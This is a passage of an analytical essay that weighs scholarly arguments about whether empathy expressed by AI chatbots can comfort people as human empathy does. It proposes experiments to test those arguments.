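In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues use this gap by asking how AI's expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them, leaving aside whether AI can empathize. They cite research in which people confided more in virtual agents than in humans because they worried less about being judged. This directly undermines the medical argument, since getting patients to talk is one of the three benefits.

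A stronger version of the argument relies on what the patient believes. If comfort depends on believing that someone feels for you, and an honest service has to tell users they are talking to AI, then an honest chatbot can't give that comfort. Inzlicht and colleagues accept the point about honesty, calling empathic AI without transparency manipulative. *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube comments, quotes a person who said their therapist's horror at their childhood really started the healing. A user who thinks nobody is horrified has little reason to be moved when a chatbot writes that it is.

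The experiments with labels suggest that this belief matters, but people could still find a reply highly empathic when they knew AI had written it. The belief-based argument would fail for the medical benefits if patients who knew they were talking to AI shared as much information, followed treatment as closely and coped as well as the patients of empathic doctors.

Montemayor and colleagues also object to simulated empathy on moral grounds. They consider it manipulative because it triggers social responses in the patient's brain when nobody is there to share the emotion. Labeling the chatbot as an AI would not fully answer this objection, since a patient may respond emotionally to a chatbot despite knowing what it is.

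They also argue that AI could care for people only by accident, because it has no intention to help. If they mean that AI is unreliable, the argument is poor. A smoke alarm has no intentions, but it reliably goes off in a fire, and researchers can count how often an AI's replies help or harm. If they mean that even reliable help isn't care without an intention to help, they are making a claim about value, which such counts can't refute. The same is true of the argument in *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* that patients can justifiably expect mutual recognition from whoever treats them.

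### Empathy that costs nothing

The neuroscientist Anat Perry gives a different reason for valuing human empathy. *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) argues that empathy means something because it is demanding and limited. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, including Perry, develop this idea, arguing that people have little time and emotional energy to spare, often avoid empathizing, and save most of their empathy for those close to them. Giving it therefore shows that the recipient matters. A friend who answers a frightened person at two in the morning gives up sleep to do so, and the person knows it. A chatbot gives up nothing and would respond as warmly to anyone, so its warmth doesn't show that the recipient matters.

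This would explain why the same words can seem more caring when people think a human wrote them. Perry led the nine studies that found this, according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025). But a human label leads people to believe both that somebody feels something and that somebody made an effort, so the studies don't favor Perry's explanation over Montemayor and colleagues'.

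Researchers could separate the effect of time spent from the effect of human authorship by attributing every reply to a human and telling some readers that the reply took half an hour to write and others that it took a minute. If both groups felt equally cared for, that would count against Perry's claim about effects.

*The Anti-Anti Approach* (Inzlicht, 2024) explains that Inzlicht and colleagues wrote their defense of empathic AI partly in answer to Perry. They argue that the effort that human empathy takes is also a weakness, because people get tired, avoid empathizing with strangers and favor their own group, whereas a chatbot's replies stay patient. They concede, however, that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them in particular, and call this "an open empirical question".

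Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, concede less. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug someone from another group. They argue that the people hugged would hardly think the hug less genuine for that reason. They may be right, but the person giving the hug still spent time and risked a rebuff. Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine an AI tuned to treat one person as more important than anyone else. A company could run a million of these, one for each user, and the users would know that they got this treatment because they subscribed.

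Their best point is that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of it. A mother's empathy is valuable even if her child doubts that it is genuine. This weakens Perry's case insofar as it rests on people's reactions to an AI label, because those reactions may change. But it also helps her, because if empathy can have a value that the recipient doesn't notice, a chatbot's replies can lack that value without the user noticing.

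Perry's argument applies more strongly to some humans than to others. A crisis line volunteer's reply shows that somebody gave up an evening to help strangers, but not that this texter is special to the volunteer, who replies to whoever writes in. The reply therefore shows more than a chatbot's can, but less than a friend's.

### Giving as well as receiving

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial in which students texted a peer or a chatbot, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Doing both makes them feel that they matter. A chatbot needs nothing, so its users never get to give anything back. Li told UBC that this "may be the missing ingredient with AI companions".

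The trial is consistent with this, since students with human partners became less lonely and were also more likely to respond in kind. But the researchers assigned partners without separately assigning the opportunity to give support, and people may respond in kind because they already feel close. To test Li's idea, researchers could pair students with peers and, in half the pairs, have one student do all the confiding and the other all the comforting. If loneliness fell as much among students who only received support as among those who did both, giving support would not explain why the students with human partners became less lonely.

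There is better evidence that giving support eases the giver's own distress. People who helped strangers reinterpret their problems felt better themselves. But Li's idea can't be true of all support, because therapists and crisis counselors don't ask their clients for comfort, and clients improve anyway. The idea more plausibly describes friendship than what someone needs during one bad night.

*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* applies a similar idea to society as a whole. It predicts that people will stop seeking and giving empathy, because asking another person is often an imposition and may bring only unwelcome advice, while AI is always available. Osmonbekov reports that people in the French trial who chatted with AI daily spent less time in person with friends and family, which fits the prediction. Evidence that regular chatbot users still confide in their friends and comfort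 them as often as before would count against it. The argument also depends on AI comforting people fairly well, at least briefly, because otherwise they would have no reason to stop asking their friends, so it is inconsistent with the view that AI comforts no one.

Nicholas Epley, who studied the bonds people form by phone and email, told Osmonbekov that a conversation with a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person "because, in the end, there's nothing there". Being known must mean more than the other party having information about you, since the students' human partners were near strangers, and a chatbot with a good memory could have a great deal of information about someone after a year.

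Epley's claim must therefore be that it matters to be known by *someone*. Researchers could test whether people feel known by asking them. If long-term users felt as well known by a chatbot as other people do by their friends, the claim about effects would be wrong. Epley could still answer that these users were mistaken, but that would be a claim about value or about the nature of AI. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger, also quoted by Osmonbekov, describes the temporary relief a chatbot can bring as "not nothing".

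### Coming over, calling for help and staying

A friend's text may be calming partly because the friend could come in person. The Irish bodies make a related argument that an AI therapist has no legal or ethical obligation to alert others when someone is at risk, and no ability to do so. *When AI starts sounding like a therapist*, a blog post on the website of BACP, another British counseling body, adds that AI "carries no responsibility if its words make things worse".

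These objections combine things that no software can do with things that a particular service may not do.

| What the person may need | Could a text-based AI service provide it? |
|---|---|
| A hug | No, and neither could a human who only texts |
| A call to a relative or an ambulance | Yes, if its makers build this in and it knows whom to call and where the person is |
| Someone to hold responsible | The law can hold the company responsible, but the program can't feel guilt or lose a license |
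| Company for years | The service could last that long, but the company could also change it or shut it down |

The claim that AI cannot alert others is therefore false of software in general, though it may be true of a given chatbot. One working system that reliably got help to people in danger would refute it. Such a system would still be difficult to build, because a chatbot that called an ambulance too readily would frighten people who only wanted to talk, and might lead them to hide suicidal thoughts. A legislature could also change the legal duties by requiring companies to act on signs of danger. A safety record could not settle whether a program can have an *ethical* duty, because that is a philosophical question.

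Not every human can provide every kind of support. A crisis counselor can send emergency services but won't visit, and the texter may never speak to the same counselor again. The argument that only a human can stay in your life is therefore an argument for friends and family, although they sometimes leave too.

Researchers could test how much expecting practical help calms people by giving frightened people the same chatbot and telling only half of them, truthfully, that it could bring a trained person to the phone within minutes. If that half calmed down no faster than the others, the availability of help would matter less during a text conversation than social baseline theory implies.
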